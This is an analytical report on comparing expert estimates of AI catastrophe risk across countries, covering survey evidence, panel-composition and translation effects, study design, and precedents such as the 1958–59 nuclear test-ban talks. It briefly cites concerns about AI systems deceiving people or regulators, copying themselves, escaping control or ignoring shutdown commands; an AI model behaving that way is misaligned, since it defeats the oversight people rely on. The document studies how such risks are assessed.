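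Safety researchers also have interests, since their grants and reputations depend on other people taking the danger seriously. The nuclear and biological risk experts in the 2022 tournament had much less to gain from alarm about AI. Their median estimate for extinction by AI was 2%, close to the AI experts' 3% and well above the superforecasters' 0.38%, so a professional stake in AI can explain only a small part of the gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters.

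## What is known about differences between countries

Researchers know much less about differences between countries than about differences between professions. The most direct evidence comes from the surveys of published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Grace and colleagues report that in all three surveys, respondents with a first degree from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task significantly sooner than respondents with a first degree from North America did.

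### Earlier dates but a similar sense of danger

In 2023, Asian-educated respondents put this milestone 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. The regional gap appeared in three surveys, so it is probably not due to chance. The answers about danger are mixed, even though earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare. The table gives the 2023 medians by region of first degree.

| Outcome | Asia | North America | Elsewhere |
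|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power | 10% | 5% | 5% (Europe) |
| Long-run outcome "extremely bad" | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Long-run outcome "on balance bad" | 10% | 15% | 17.5% |
| Long-run outcome "on balance good" | 30% | 25% | 25% |
| Long-run outcome "extremely good" | 15% | 10% | 10% |

The extinction medians differ by a factor of two. Grace and colleagues report no test of whether chance could explain this, and the difference may be smaller than it looks. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move a group's median from 5% to 10%. The median moved that much between two wordings of the extinction question, although the share of respondents who answered at least 10% differed by only four percentage points.

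The regional gap in the worst category disappears on the question about long-run outcomes, which every respondent answered. On the same question, the Asian-educated group put more weight on good outcomes. Grace and colleagues emphasize the similarity between regions and take it as evidence that most AI researchers see a real risk.

All of this is weak evidence about any one country because "Asia" is such a broad category. Second-hand reports about researchers in China suggest the opposite about timing. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), interviewees who knew Chinese research communities described widespread skepticism there about an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves. One said that Chinese companies simply want to make money from AI. Interviewees described similar doubts in Germany and the United Kingdom.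 The paper calls these international comparisons speculative.

### Collections of worried statements

In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compiled public statements by prominent scientists, officials and policy experts. For China, they searched for the Chinese terms for general AI, existential risk and alignment. They found a paper in which Peking University computer scientists warned that an intelligence explosion would be catastrophic by default, and a statement in which a national standards body told companies to be cautious with models that can deceive people or copy themselves. The American statements include congressional testimony by Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, about losing control of AI.

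These statements show that some influential people in both countries take extreme risks seriously. They can't show how many do, because Wasil and Durgin looked only for statements that acknowledged such risks and did not attempt a systematic search. The same search could produce equally alarming lists from two countries even if 50% of experts were worried in one and 5% in the other. The people quoted were also not answering a common question. The closest any of them came to giving a probability was a US congressman's remark that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of humanity's end would deserve attention.

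Other comparisons have similar limits. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a newer collection of Chinese statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), but as the title indicates, it selected statements that seemed promising. Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) were more systematic in *Promising Topics for U.S.–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, coding 44 government and company documents line by line in the original languages. They found considerable overlap in concerns about opaque algorithms and unreliable systems. But policy documents are negotiated texts and don't show what their drafters think will happen.

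In Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, a participant in talks between the two countries remarks that many experts on both sides share similar concerns. That may well be true, but experts who share a concern can still differ a hundredfold in how probable they think it is. One might put loss of control at 0.1% and another at 10%.

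### A thousand students in Beijing

In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking universities, China's two most prestigious. Only 17% agreed that AI could pose an extinction-level threat, while 64% disagreed. In an earlier YouGov poll of 1,000 American adults, 44% called such an outcome very or somewhat likely.

This apparent national gap comes from comparing elite students with the general public, in surveys a year apart with different answer options. The gap disappears on a question about possible causes of human extinction. The students ranked misaligned AI last, behind nuclear war, pandemics, climate change and natural disasters, and American adults also ranked AI lowest when the polling group Rethink Priorities asked them a very similar question. Yet when Corvino and Li asked the students which AI risks concerned them most, existential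 risk received the second-highest number of first-choice votes, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

The difference in general optimism is more convincing. Four-fifths of the students thought AI would do more good than harm. That is close to the 78% of Chinese respondents in a 2022 Ipsos survey who thought AI's benefits outweighed its drawbacks, a view shared by only 35% of Americans. Someone can expect AI to do more good than harm and still see a 5% chance of disaster, as many of the published researchers did.

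The students' views also differed by university. Those at Tsinghua, who reported knowing more about AI, were less inclined than those at Peking University to think it would ever surpass human intelligence. If views differ between two universities in the same city, the "Chinese view" found by an elicitation will depend on whom the organizers ask.

The survey was not designed as an expert elicitation. Most students are not specialists, and they expressed agreement or disagreement instead of giving a probability for a defined event by a fixed date. They also gave no reasons and answered no seed questions.

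Corvino and Li also describe a survey closer to the expert pool, which the Center for Long-Term AI in Beijing conducted among students and scholars in AI-related fields. In that survey, 76% thought "strong AI" was possible, though most did not expect it before 2050. In the 2023 author survey, the combined forecast for machines outperforming people at every task was 2047, and the Asian-educated group expected it sooner than the rest. It is unclear whether the two results conflict, because "strong AI" may not mean the same thing as the author survey's milestone, and the two groups of respondents may not be comparable.

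### Seventeen experts from Asia

The 272 experts in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues worked in 37 countries, but most were in North America or Europe, which limits the study's use for comparing countries. The study lists a region for only 211 of them. Of these, 91 were in North America and 76 in Europe, together 79%. Another 17 were in Asia, 6 in the Middle East, 3 in Latin America and the Caribbean, and 2 in Africa.

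Saeri and colleagues state that all their data are public, but their paper reports severity ratings for the whole panel, not by region. A regional comparison would be nearly worthless because some regions had so few experts. Each risk had between 34 and 163 raters, so if the Asian experts chose risks at the same rate as everyone else, between two and ten of them rated each risk. Those few would represent all of Asia, including India and China, and the panel's six Middle Eastern experts would represent that whole region, including the Gulf states.

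The Chinese experts in such studies may also be unusual among their colleagues. At least five of the paper's authors, many of whom also sat on the panel, work at Tsinghua or at Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organization. They are well qualified but not a representative sample of Chinese engineers.

### The same opinions in different proportions

Suppose safety researchers in every country put the risk of catastrophe at 10%, and all other AI researchers put it at 2%. A panel in Country A that is 80% safety researchers would give an average estimate of 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 2% = 8.4%. A panel in Country B that is 20% safety researchers would give an average of 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.6%. The medians would be even further apart, at 10% and 2%. Officials comparing the medians would see a fivefold difference between the countries, although no expert's opinion depends on nationality.

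Organizers could easily produce a gap between countries' risk estimates by accident, through how they recruit experts. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that an internationally connected group in China created a national AI safety association, which has given prominence to experts who appear sincerely worried about catastrophe. A foreign organizer who recruited a Chinese panel through that association would probably get high estimates, while a Chinese ministry that nominated engineers from industry might get low ones. Panels can also differ in their familiarity with safety research, which Field linked to greater concern.

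Analysts can remove the effect of composition by calculating what each panel's average would be if both had the same mix of researchers. With equal numbers of safety and other researchers, the two panels above would both average 6%.

If researchers of the same type give different answers in the two countries, matching the mix may remove only part of the gap. Suppose Country B's safety researchers say 6% and its other researchers say 1%, while Country A's still say 10% and 2%. With the original mixes, the averages are 8.4% for Country A and 2% for Country B, a gap of 6.4 percentage points. With equal numbers of each type, they are 6% and 3.5%, so the gap falls to 2.5 points. The gap would be 3.4 points if both panels were 80% safety researchers and 1.6 points if both were 20%, so the analysts should choose the mix before they see any answers.

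This adjustment can also remove real differences between countries. Country B may have few safety researchers because its scientists considered the danger carefully and judged it small, in which case the shortage reflects national opinion. Or the state may not fund the field. Organizers can't tell which from the adjusted figures, so they should publish the raw and adjusted gaps together, along with each profession's answers.

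### Words, scales and caution

Translation can create a gap between the answers of even perfectly matched panels. The Chinese word *kěnéng* can mean anything from "possible" to "probable," so if a translator uses it for "likely," people may agree with the Chinese sentence who would reject the English one. Chinese also uses one word, *ānquán*, for both safety and security, so a question about "AI safety risks" could bring to mind hacking, or the politically forbidden content that is prominent in the Chinese security standards quoted by Wasil and Durgin. Corvino and Li could not translate "transformative AI" literally and used the Chinese for "frontier AI," which is more familiar but doesn't mean quite the same thing.

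Using numbers avoids part of this problem. For some questions, Grace and colleagues printed a range beside each verbal answer, such as 41–60% beside "even chance," so respondents did not have to guess what the words meant. But numbers don't help if the description of the event means something different in each language.

People may also use rating scales differently. Some avoid the ends of a scale out of modesty or caution, while others choose them readily. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which compares ratings from Germany and China, reports that every Chinese respondent gave criminal misuse of AI the highest possible risk rating. Because they all chose the maximum, nobody can tell whether they were all extremely worried or whether some used the top of the scale for a concern that a German would have rated lower. A probability scale has no such ceiling in practice, but habits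 can still affect the answers. For example, an expert who was taught never to claim certainty may be unwilling to answer below 1%.

The effect of political pressure on experts' estimates is harder to measure. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (September 2026) reported that Beijing had dismissed Silicon Valley's warnings as "fearmongering." A scientist in a Chinese state laboratory who privately believed the risk was 10% would have reason to give a lower number. But a low number may be sincere. The Straits Times' *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (2026) says many people in China see doomsday warnings as remote and distinctly Western, and the expected response there to a rogue AI would be to cut the power and detain those responsible. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, an essay on three prominent researchers, cautions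 that China's politics make their public views hard to interpret.

The caution in *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* also applies to Americans, though less strongly. Siddiqui and colleagues note that the second Trump administration has avoided the word "safety," and quote Vice President JD Vance as saying that "The AI future will not be won by hand-wringing about safety." Researchers who depend on federal grants could become guarded about discussing safety, and company staff have to consider how their employers would react.

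People may not answer freely even when promised anonymity. Corvino and Li kept their students' answers anonymous but needed their WeChat IDs to pay them, and they acknowledge that fear of the state could have influenced the replies. The students strongly supported government regulation of AI and cooperation with the United States, both of which the Chinese government favors. Their support for regulation, at least, isn't clear evidence of fear, because large majorities of Americans also supported it in several polls.

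Survey researchers have a stronger protection called randomized response. Suppose organizers ask each expert whether their probability of catastrophe is above 1%, and have them roll a die in private. An expert who rolls a one answers "yes" and an expert who rolls a six answers "no," whatever they believe. Everyone else answers truthfully. If π is the share of experts whose true answer is "yes," the expected share of "yes" answers is

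1/6 + (2/3)π

If 40% say "yes," then π is 35%. An official who obtained one expert's "yes" could not know whether it was the expert's real answer or the result of the die roll. However, the method needs more than twice as many people for the same precision, and it gives only the share above a threshold, not the experts' reasons.

### A study that could separate nationality from everything else

To find out whether nationality matters, organizers would need to compare experts who differ in little else. They could start by using the same written criteria in each country to list experts in fields such as machine learning, AI safety, cybersecurity and biosecurity. The lists should include authors who publish only in Chinese or another national language. Organizers would then match the national panels within each field on employer type, seniority and familiarity with safety research, and question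 everyone in the same few weeks because opinions about AI can change quickly.

Translators would put the questions into each language, and others who had not seen the originals would translate them back to expose differences. As a further check, the organizers would randomly assign half of the bilingual Chinese experts to the Chinese version and half to the English one. Any gap beyond chance would come from the language. If the medians were 1% in Chinese and 3% in English, for example, translation alone could produce an apparent threefold difference between countries.

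All the experts would also answer some questions unrelated to AI, such as the chance of a very large earthquake somewhere in the world next year. If one panel gave higher numbers on these too, its higher estimate for AI might partly reflect how its members use probabilities. To measure the effect of pressure, the organizers could collect some answers through randomized response and compare the share of estimates above 1% with the share among experts who answered directly.

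The study would need far more people than the 17 Asian experts in the Delphi. Estimates of rare events tend to differ by factors, so the analysts would compare the logarithms of the odds. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% significance level, each country needs about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

experts, where σ is the standard deviation of the log odds within a country and δ is the difference to detect. Suppose σ is 2, which means that if the median is 2%, the middle half of the answers runs from about 0.5% to 7%. Detecting a twofold difference in odds (δ = ln 2, or 0.69) would take about 131 experts per country. For a fivefold difference, about 25 would do. With 17 on each side, only a difference of about sevenfold would be reasonably sure to show up. Close matching would reduce these numbers somewhat, because it removes some of the variation within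 each comparison.

At the 8.5% participation rate that LEAP achieved among its listed computer scientists, recruiting 131 experts would take about 1,500 invitations in each country. That is feasible for machine learning experts in China or the United States, but probably not for biosecurity specialists who also understand AI. Smaller countries could still take part, because comparing 30 suitable experts with a panel of 131 would have a good chance of detecting a threefold difference.

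The organizers could learn more by including researchers who have moved between countries. If researchers educated in China but working in the United States answered like their American colleagues, and differently from matched researchers in China, the gap would probably have more to do with current surroundings than with education. This result would not be proof, because people who emigrate may have held different views before they left. Asking researchers the same questions before and after they moved, in either direction, would be slower but more convincing.

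## Precedents from nuclear tests, reactor safety, sea level and food safety

A study that matched experts across countries would be new for AI, but governments have used experts from several countries to assess other dangers. The closest parallel to two rival national panels is from the Cold War, when American and Soviet scientists tried to determine whether a country could test nuclear weapons in secret. They agreed in 1958, but a year later both sides examined the same measurements and split entirely along national lines. Three later cases, on reactor accidents, ice sheets and foodborne disease, had friendlier participants and more formal methods.

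### Rival governments choose their experts

By 1958, public alarm about radioactive fallout had led the American and Soviet governments to consider a ban on nuclear tests. As Barth explains in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, President Eisenhower wanted scientists to agree on a way to catch violations before diplomats began negotiating. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, first replied that technical experts could not solve a political problem, then accepted. The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from July 1 to August 21, 1958.

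Each side chose its own experts. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* from a planning meeting that May shows that Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the United States to provide the chairman of the Western team and pick its British, French and Canadian members, who would serve as individuals and not as representatives of their governments. One official at the meeting argued for a chairman known to favor a test ban, so that the Soviet Union could not blame a failure on the choice.

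The three American members were an opponent of a test ban, a moderate supporter and a neutral chairman, the physicist James Fisk. According to Richards and Zavales (1996) in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, the Soviet team, under the geophysicist Yevgeny Fedorov, included a senior diplomat, while the State Department sent only three fairly junior observers. The Americans had balanced their panel by opinion on the ban, which is unusual and sensible, but the two governments had different ideas of what kind of meeting it was.

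Their task was to say which methods could detect a nuclear explosion and what network of monitoring posts would be needed. The conference was not a structured elicitation in the modern sense, since nobody collected individual probabilities or combined them with a formula. The scientists negotiated a single text. Scoville, in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, describes how the Soviet side spent the first two days seeking a promise that testing would stop if the conference succeeded. The Western side refused, and the Soviet delegation gave way after a day's break, apparently to get instructions. (Scoville advised the American delegation and worked for the Central Intelligence Agency, so his is one side's account.)

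### How they reached agreement

Explosions in the air produce pressure waves and radioactive debris, which both sides thought they could detect. A deep underground explosion may release no debris, and then the only distant sign is a tremor that resembles a small earthquake. In 1958 seismologists relied on one test to tell the two apart. An explosion pushes the ground outward in every direction, so the first movement should be upward at every station, whereas an earthquake usually pulls the ground inward in some directions, so the first movement should be downward at some stations. Background noise can hide that first movement if the signal is weak.

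The experts had data from only one contained underground nuclear explosion, an American test called Rainier with a yield equivalent to 1,700 tons of TNT. They relied on this single case to recommend a worldwide network for detecting underground explosions. They recommended no detection system for explosions at very high altitude because they had no measurements to share.

Fedorov proposed 100 to 110 posts. Two young American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of underground events of 1 kiloton or more would take about 650 posts, and Fedorov made clear that this was unacceptable. The head of the British delegation, William Penney, then outlined a network of 160 to 170 land posts and about ten ships, designed to work well at 5 kilotons instead of 1, and both sides accepted it. According to Scoville, the Soviet scientists thought 130 posts would be enough but agreed to the Western number,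 which meant 15 to 20 posts on Soviet territory with at least 30 staff each.

The gap between 110 and 650 posts therefore closed mainly because the experts changed the question, without either side persuading the other about 1-kiloton explosions. The US government had also not told its delegation how small a secret test would have to be to no longer matter, which was a political decision.

The experts expected that even at 5 kilotons, the network would fail to identify 20 to 100 earthquakes a year, and that inspectors would have to visit the sites. Richards and Zavales report that 20 was the Soviet estimate and 100 the American one, so the joint range simply spanned the two national estimates. *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, restated the range as two to eight occasions a month on which one side would have to suspect the other of cheating.

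The scientists changed one another's minds on some points. The Soviet delegation proposed long detection ranges for sound waves, based on theory. Three Western scientists worked overnight on more than 200 observations of real tests and found that the practical ranges were much shorter. The Soviet side accepted nearly all of their draft. Scoville adds that many American delegates had arrived suspecting that the Soviets planned to test in secret, and that everyone he asked no longer believed this by the end. He reasoned that a government planning to cheat would not have pressed for a network sensitive enough to detect 1-kiloton explosions.

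Eisenhower responded to the experts' findings by proposing treaty negotiations the day after the conference ended. A week later, the Soviet and American missions each asked the United Nations to circulate the findings, according to the letters in the UN Security Council's *Rapport de la conférence d'experts* (1958).

### Five more explosions

In October 1958, just before the treaty talks opened, the United States carried out the Hardtack II test series, which included five underground explosions that produced useful seismic signals. The US State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* from that December summarizes American scientists' conclusions. They found that the signals were only about 60% as strong as the Rainier test had led them to expect, and that the first movement was harder to see. They concluded that the detection performance the experts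 had promised at 5 kilotons would apply at about 20 kilotons instead.

Officials decided they had to reopen the question. Fisk told them that the new data were more reliable than those from Rainier but that further tests could move the estimate in either direction. They also decided to show good faith by informing the Soviet delegation before the American public, despite the risk of a leak. The chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, predicted that the Soviets would be suspicious at first but would probably accept the data as accurate.

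He was wrong. Soviet negotiators refused for most of 1959 to discuss the new data. They had some reason for suspicion, because all the measurements came from American explosions and the Soviet Union had not yet carried out an underground nuclear test. The revision would also have justified many more inspections on Soviet soil. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the network would leave 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year unidentified at 5 kilotons, instead of 20 to 100.

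A panel of American scientists met in January 1959 to see whether better technology could restore the lost performance. The US State Department's *Report of the Panel on Seismic Improvement* proposed putting 100 seismometers at each post instead of ten, and surrounding each post in earthquake zones with about 35 small unmanned stations. The panel also warned that all the estimates rested on a very small sample of explosions. Its proposals were technically promising, but a Soviet official could see that they meant far more foreign-designed equipment in the Soviet Union.

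### The same data, read two ways

In November 1959 the Soviet Union finally agreed to send its seismologists to a second technical meeting, where Fedorov and Fisk again led the two delegations. The American scientists had instructions to update the estimates using the new data, while the Soviet scientists had instructions to defend the 1958 text, which Fedorov treated as binding. He called the American findings "views", not facts.

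The central dispute concerned how strong a tremor an explosion of a given size would cause. Seismologists measure this by magnitude, a scale on which each whole step means ground movement ten times as large. If Y is the yield in kilotons, the two delegations fitted these formulas to the American explosions:

American: M = 3.65 + log Y

Soviet: M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y

Earthquakes become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so an explosion that causes a weaker tremor must be distinguished from many more earthquakes. The last column of the table uses this rule to show how many times more earthquakes the American formula implies.

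| Yield | Magnitude, American formula | Magnitude, Soviet formula | Ratio of earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kiloton | 3.65 | 4.20 | 3.5 |
| 5 kilotons | 4.35 | 4.67 | 2.1 |
| 20 kilotons | 4.95 | 5.07 | 1.3 |

The formulas give nearly the same results for large explosions but diverge for the small ones that a cheat would choose. In 1958 the experts had estimated that 10,000 earthquakes a year were stronger than a 1-kiloton explosion. The Americans now estimated 25,000, while the Soviet scientists estimated 7,400 and later 3,000. The American estimate was 3.4 times the first Soviet one, so the choice of formula could account for almost all of that gap.

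The choice of formula depended on which measurements to trust. The Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to leave out stations between 1,100 and 2,500 kilometers from the explosion, where layers deep in the Earth weaken the waves. Leaving them out raised the average magnitude. Romney insisted on using every reading, and the American statistician John Tukey said other statisticians would find the Soviet procedure peculiar. Richards and Zavales, writing with decades more data, take Riznichenko's objection seriously. They give less weight to the complaint that the American seismographs did not exactly match the 1958 specifications.

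The delegations also argued over a new American theory that a bomb exploded in a huge underground cavity would produce a signal up to 300 times weaker. Hans Bethe, a prominent supporter of a test ban, and Albert Latter, an opponent, both presented the case for the theory. One Soviet scientist replied that a cavity would make essentially no difference, and another said it might strengthen the signal. Barth writes that the Soviet side dismissed the theory as speculation. According to Richards and Zavales, the Soviet side eventually accepted the theory but did not accept that anyone could make it work in practice.

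Barth found that by the end, every scientist's position on the technical questions matched his nationality, even though the Americans disagreed among themselves about a test ban. He found no instruction telling the American scientists to disagree with the Soviet ones, and no sign in the official records that the Soviet scientists doubted their own arguments. This suggests that a promise not to instruct experts would not be enough to prevent a national split in a joint elicitation on AI. However, the case does not isolate the effect of nationality, because the two groups also had different terms of reference, different access to the original data and governments that feared different mistakes.

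The meeting ended without a joint conclusion. The scientists attached one list of agreed improvements and separate Soviet, British and American statements to their account of the proceedings. The next year, Soviet scientists discussed a shared seismic research program with their Western colleagues, but their government then disavowed what they had said, according to the US State Department's 1960 *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*.

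Negotiators made more progress when they stopped arguing about yield and discussed seismic magnitude instead. In early 1960 the United States proposed banning underground tests above magnitude 4.75, and the Soviet Union accepted that limit. Seismographs record ground movement directly, so the two sides could apply the limit without agreeing on a formula for converting magnitude to yield. But they still disagreed about inspections and a moratorium on smaller tests, and the 1963 treaty did not ban underground tests.

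### Who was right?

The revised American estimate was much too pessimistic. Romney had counted about 20,000 earthquakes a year of magnitude 4 or above, but Richards and Zavales put the number at about 7,500. He had also expected the network to leave 100 to 500 earthquakes a year unidentified at 5 kilotons in the Soviet Union and China alone. By the early 1970s it was clear that the number was close to zero. Some of the difference came from methods that nobody had in 1959, but the earthquake count was wrong.

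The additional data had therefore moved the official American estimate further from the truth. Richards and Zavales think that the low opinion of seismology in 1963 did much to prevent a complete ban, and that within a few years monitoring reached the standard the United States wanted. Countries went on to carry out more than 1,500 underground nuclear explosions.

The 1958 conference also ended without the two governments agreeing on how new evidence would change the experts' estimate, so one of them saw the first revision as an attempt to change the terms. In March 1959 the negotiators approved a clause for reviewing the monitoring system two years after a treaty took effect, but there was no treaty and the dispute over Hardtack had already begun.

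### Reactor accidents and equal weights

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the European Commission had a much easier relationship. Each used its own computer model to predict how a reactor accident would affect people and land, and in the 1990s both wanted to know how uncertain the predictions were. A joint project gave them a larger pool of experts than either had alone. They also expected its results to be more acceptable, technically and politically, than those of two separate studies.

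The organizers recruited American and European experts to the same panels. The subjects ranged from the spread of a radioactive cloud to contaminated food and cancer, according to CORDIS, the European Commission's research information service. The first two panels had eight members each, and experts across the whole project answered 1,920 questions. The analysts asked for ranges for quantities measurable in principle, such as how much material would settle on the ground, rather than for the settings inside either model. Harper explains in *Joint USNRC/EC consequence uncertainty study* that the answers were meant to apply to a broad range of commercial nuclear plants.

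The sponsors' principle was to seat equal numbers of experts from each side and give every expert the same weight. On a panel with four Americans and four Europeans, each expert has an eighth of the total weight and each side has half, so weighting the experts equally gives the same result as weighting the sides equally. Analysts sometimes call this approach political consensus, because the weights reflect whom the experts represent.

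The European team had also prepared seed questions with help from British, German and Dutch research institutes, and Cooke's university, Delft, took part in the project. The sponsors still used equal weights for the joint results. If two friendly regulators preferred not to rank each other's experts, rivals are unlikely to start by doing so.

The sponsors shared the experts' answers, but each ran them through its own model and drew its own conclusions about its own plants. Rival governments could do something similar. For example, they could agree on a joint estimate of how often AI-assisted attacks succeed, then each calculate their own losses. This would be less ambitious than agreeing on the probability of a catastrophe, but it would give them less to disagree about.

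### Two workshops on melting ice

In 2018 the glaciologist Jonathan Bamber and his colleagues, including Cooke, questioned 22 experts on how much the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica would add to sea level. They chose the experts themselves, held separate two-day workshops in the United States and Britain, and published the results in 2019.

The experts gave ranges for snowfall, surface melting and the flow of ice into the sea, for each ice sheet and for several dates up to 2300. Bamber and colleagues set the warming in advance, at either 2°C or 5°C by 2100, so that experts who disagreed about future emissions could still answer the same question about ice.

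| Warming by 2100 | Median addition to sea level | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 26 cm | 81 cm |
| 5°C | 51 cm | 178 cm |

With 5°C of warming, the upper figure is about three and a half times the median, so a coastal planner who looked only at the median would miss most of the danger. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change used the study in 2021 for its high-end projections, in which it had low confidence.

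The main estimates pool the two workshops, so they do not show whether American and European specialists disagreed. With only 22 experts, a comparison could have missed a real disagreement. If the experts had been split evenly, the two groups would have had to differ by at least about 1.2 standard deviations for a comparison to be reasonably sure of detecting it.

Bamber and colleagues weighted the experts with the classical model. Cooke and colleagues found that the model's weights were unstable when they left out three seed questions at a time. That instability is tolerable when nobody is comparing the weight given to Americans and Europeans, but it would not be if the two workshops represented rival states.

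### Food, water and 14 regions

The World Health Organization (WHO) wanted to estimate how much illness comes from food. Many foodborne germs also spread through water, animals or other people, and most countries have no data that separate these routes. A WHO task force therefore asked experts what share of each disease came from each route. If a region has a million cases of an infection and the experts attribute 40% of them to food, the estimate for food is 400,000.

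Tine Hald of the Technical University of Denmark and her colleagues described the method in 2016. The task force found experts through international networks, asked them to suggest others, and chose among the candidates by experience. It enrolled 72 people on 19 panels of six to 15 members, one panel for each hazard. Ten panels covered all 14 WHO subregions. On the other nine, experts answered only for regions they knew. Interviewers asked the experts seed questions by telephone, and analysts used their scores on these to weight their other answers.

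The estimates differed between regions in ways that local knowledge could explain. For many germs, the experts thought food accounted for a larger share of illness in richer regions, where fewer people catch infections from dirty water. The WHO used the results in its first global estimates, published in 2015, which attributed 600 million illnesses and 420,000 deaths in 2010 to contaminated food.

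The food safety elicitation is the best precedent for performance weighting across many countries. Its design helped, because cholera experts were weighted only against other cholera experts and no panel represented a single government. An elicitation on AI could similarly have one panel for cyberattacks and another for engineered diseases, each with members from every participating country. But a low weight for a food specialist did not threaten any country's most important industry, whereas a low weight for an AI expert might.

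### What is harder about AI

All four groups of experts had more theory to work with than AI experts do. The American and Soviet seismologists accepted the same wave physics and disagreed mainly over about half a magnitude unit. Ice specialists know how much ice there is to melt. AI experts may disagree about whether a system could escape human control at all, and they have no accepted equation for estimating how many people a model might kill from its test scores.

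Seismologists could also test their formulas against underground explosions of known size, and enough of these tests settled the disagreement of 1959. Researchers can likewise repeat experiments on an AI model's abilities, but they cannot repeat a catastrophe. Seed questions pose a similar difficulty. Analysts could draw them from disease records and satellite measurements of ice, which were close to what they wanted to know, whereas the AI questions that resolve soon mostly concern benchmarks, spending and small incidents.

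The experts' employers also pose a difficulty, and Geneva is again the closest precedent. Some of the American scientists came from the laboratories that designed the weapons a ban would have restricted, and neither delegation would reveal how well its country's detection system worked. Staff of AI companies and state laboratories are in much the same position, since they would be judging the danger of their employers' products and could not share everything they know.

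Seismologists could learn something about a rival country's nuclear tests without its permission, because a large explosion shakes the ground thousands of kilometers away. Outsiders can examine an AI model once its developer releases it, but an experiment inside a company's data center produces no comparable signal.

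## What a rival government would need in order to accept the result

A government that cannot observe experiments in a rival's data centers has to judge a joint risk estimate largely by how the organizers produced it. Sound science is only part of that judgment. *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) examines how scientific advice reaches decision-makers in fields such as fishing and water management, and distinguishes three qualities. Advice is credible if its users consider it scientifically sound, salient if it bears on a decision they face, and legitimate if they consider the process unbiased and respectful of their concerns. In a joint elicitation, legitimacy means that a government accepts the procedure as fair to it, whether or not it likes the result.

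An elicitation can have any one of these qualities without the other two. Suppose Country A and Country B are negotiating a treaty to limit the size of new AI models until 2032.

- A university in Country A questions well-calibrated experts under a careful protocol, but all of them are its own compatriots and the question is about extinction by 2100. The work is credible, but it doesn't help with the treaty and Country B had no part in it.
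- Country B's trade ministry asks five of its officials over a weekend how much the treaty would reduce the risk. The question is salient, but few scientists would trust the answers and Country A would not call the exercise fair.
- The two governments negotiate every detail as equals. To reach agreement, they seat retired diplomats who know little about AI and ask them whether it "may pose challenges." The process is legitimate, but the answer is neither sound nor useful.

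Cash and colleagues found that advice tends to fail if it is too weak on any one quality. The parties to the UN biodiversity convention largely ignored the Global Biodiversity Assessment because it addressed questions that did not interest them. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), participants from developing countries objected that the panel included too few of their scientists.

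Officials who can't evaluate a calibration score may judge the science by who took part. Country B's ministers could therefore consider a panel without members from their country both unfair and scientifically unsound.

### Agreeing on the question

Agreement between the two governments on the question's wording matters because a different definition of harm can change the same experts' answer about thirtyfold, as in LEAP's figures. If both governments approve the wording, neither can later call the question loaded.

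Some shared vocabulary already exists. The American and Chinese governments both signed the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, which refers to misuse of AI and to "unintended issues of control." Wasil and Durgin also quote a 2024 statement from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of unofficial meetings that includes prominent Chinese and Western scientists. The signatories warned of "catastrophic or even existential risks to humanity within our lifetimes." According to Siddiqui and colleagues, participants in these meetings have agreed on red lines for AI systems, such as replicating themselves or deceiving regulators.

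Negotiators often reach agreement by choosing vague words. "Loss of control" could mean that an AI system ignores a shutdown command for an hour or that nobody can ever stop it. Two governments can sign a declaration containing the phrase even if they read it differently, but experts can't give a meaningful probability for something so loosely defined.

Organizers could test a draft definition by describing ten invented incidents to experts in both languages and asking which ones it covers. If the two groups classified an incident differently, the drafters would rewrite the definition. If the governments still could not agree, each could write its own version, and all the experts would answer the questions using both.

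### Choosing the people

A government will find it hard to dismiss experts it nominated itself, but it can choose them for the answers it expects them to give. One remedy is to let each government strike some of the other's nominees, but this veto can remove the most outspoken experts instead of the least competent.

Suppose Country A nominates 20 experts, of whom five would put the risk of catastrophe at 20%, ten at 6% and five at 1%. Their average is 8.25% and their median is 6%. If Country B can strike five names and knows the nominees' published views, it can remove the five most worried. The average then falls to 4.3%, but the median stays at 6%. With ten strikes, Country B can bring both down to 3.5%. The governments could limit this effect by allowing only a few strikes, requiring a stated reason for each, such as an undisclosed conflict of interest, and using the median within each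 panel.

Problems also arise when governments cannot object to individual experts. In February 2026, the UN General Assembly appointed all 40 members of a new scientific panel on AI in a single vote. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*, Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert nominated by Russia, citing the expert's links to Russian institutions, including a state-owned bank, and abstained on the whole list.

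If each country supplies the same number of experts, neither can outvote the other. But this fairness can reduce accuracy, because the country with fewer specialists may have to fill its seats with weaker ones. Weighting experts by performance would correct for that, but it could give one country nearly all the influence.

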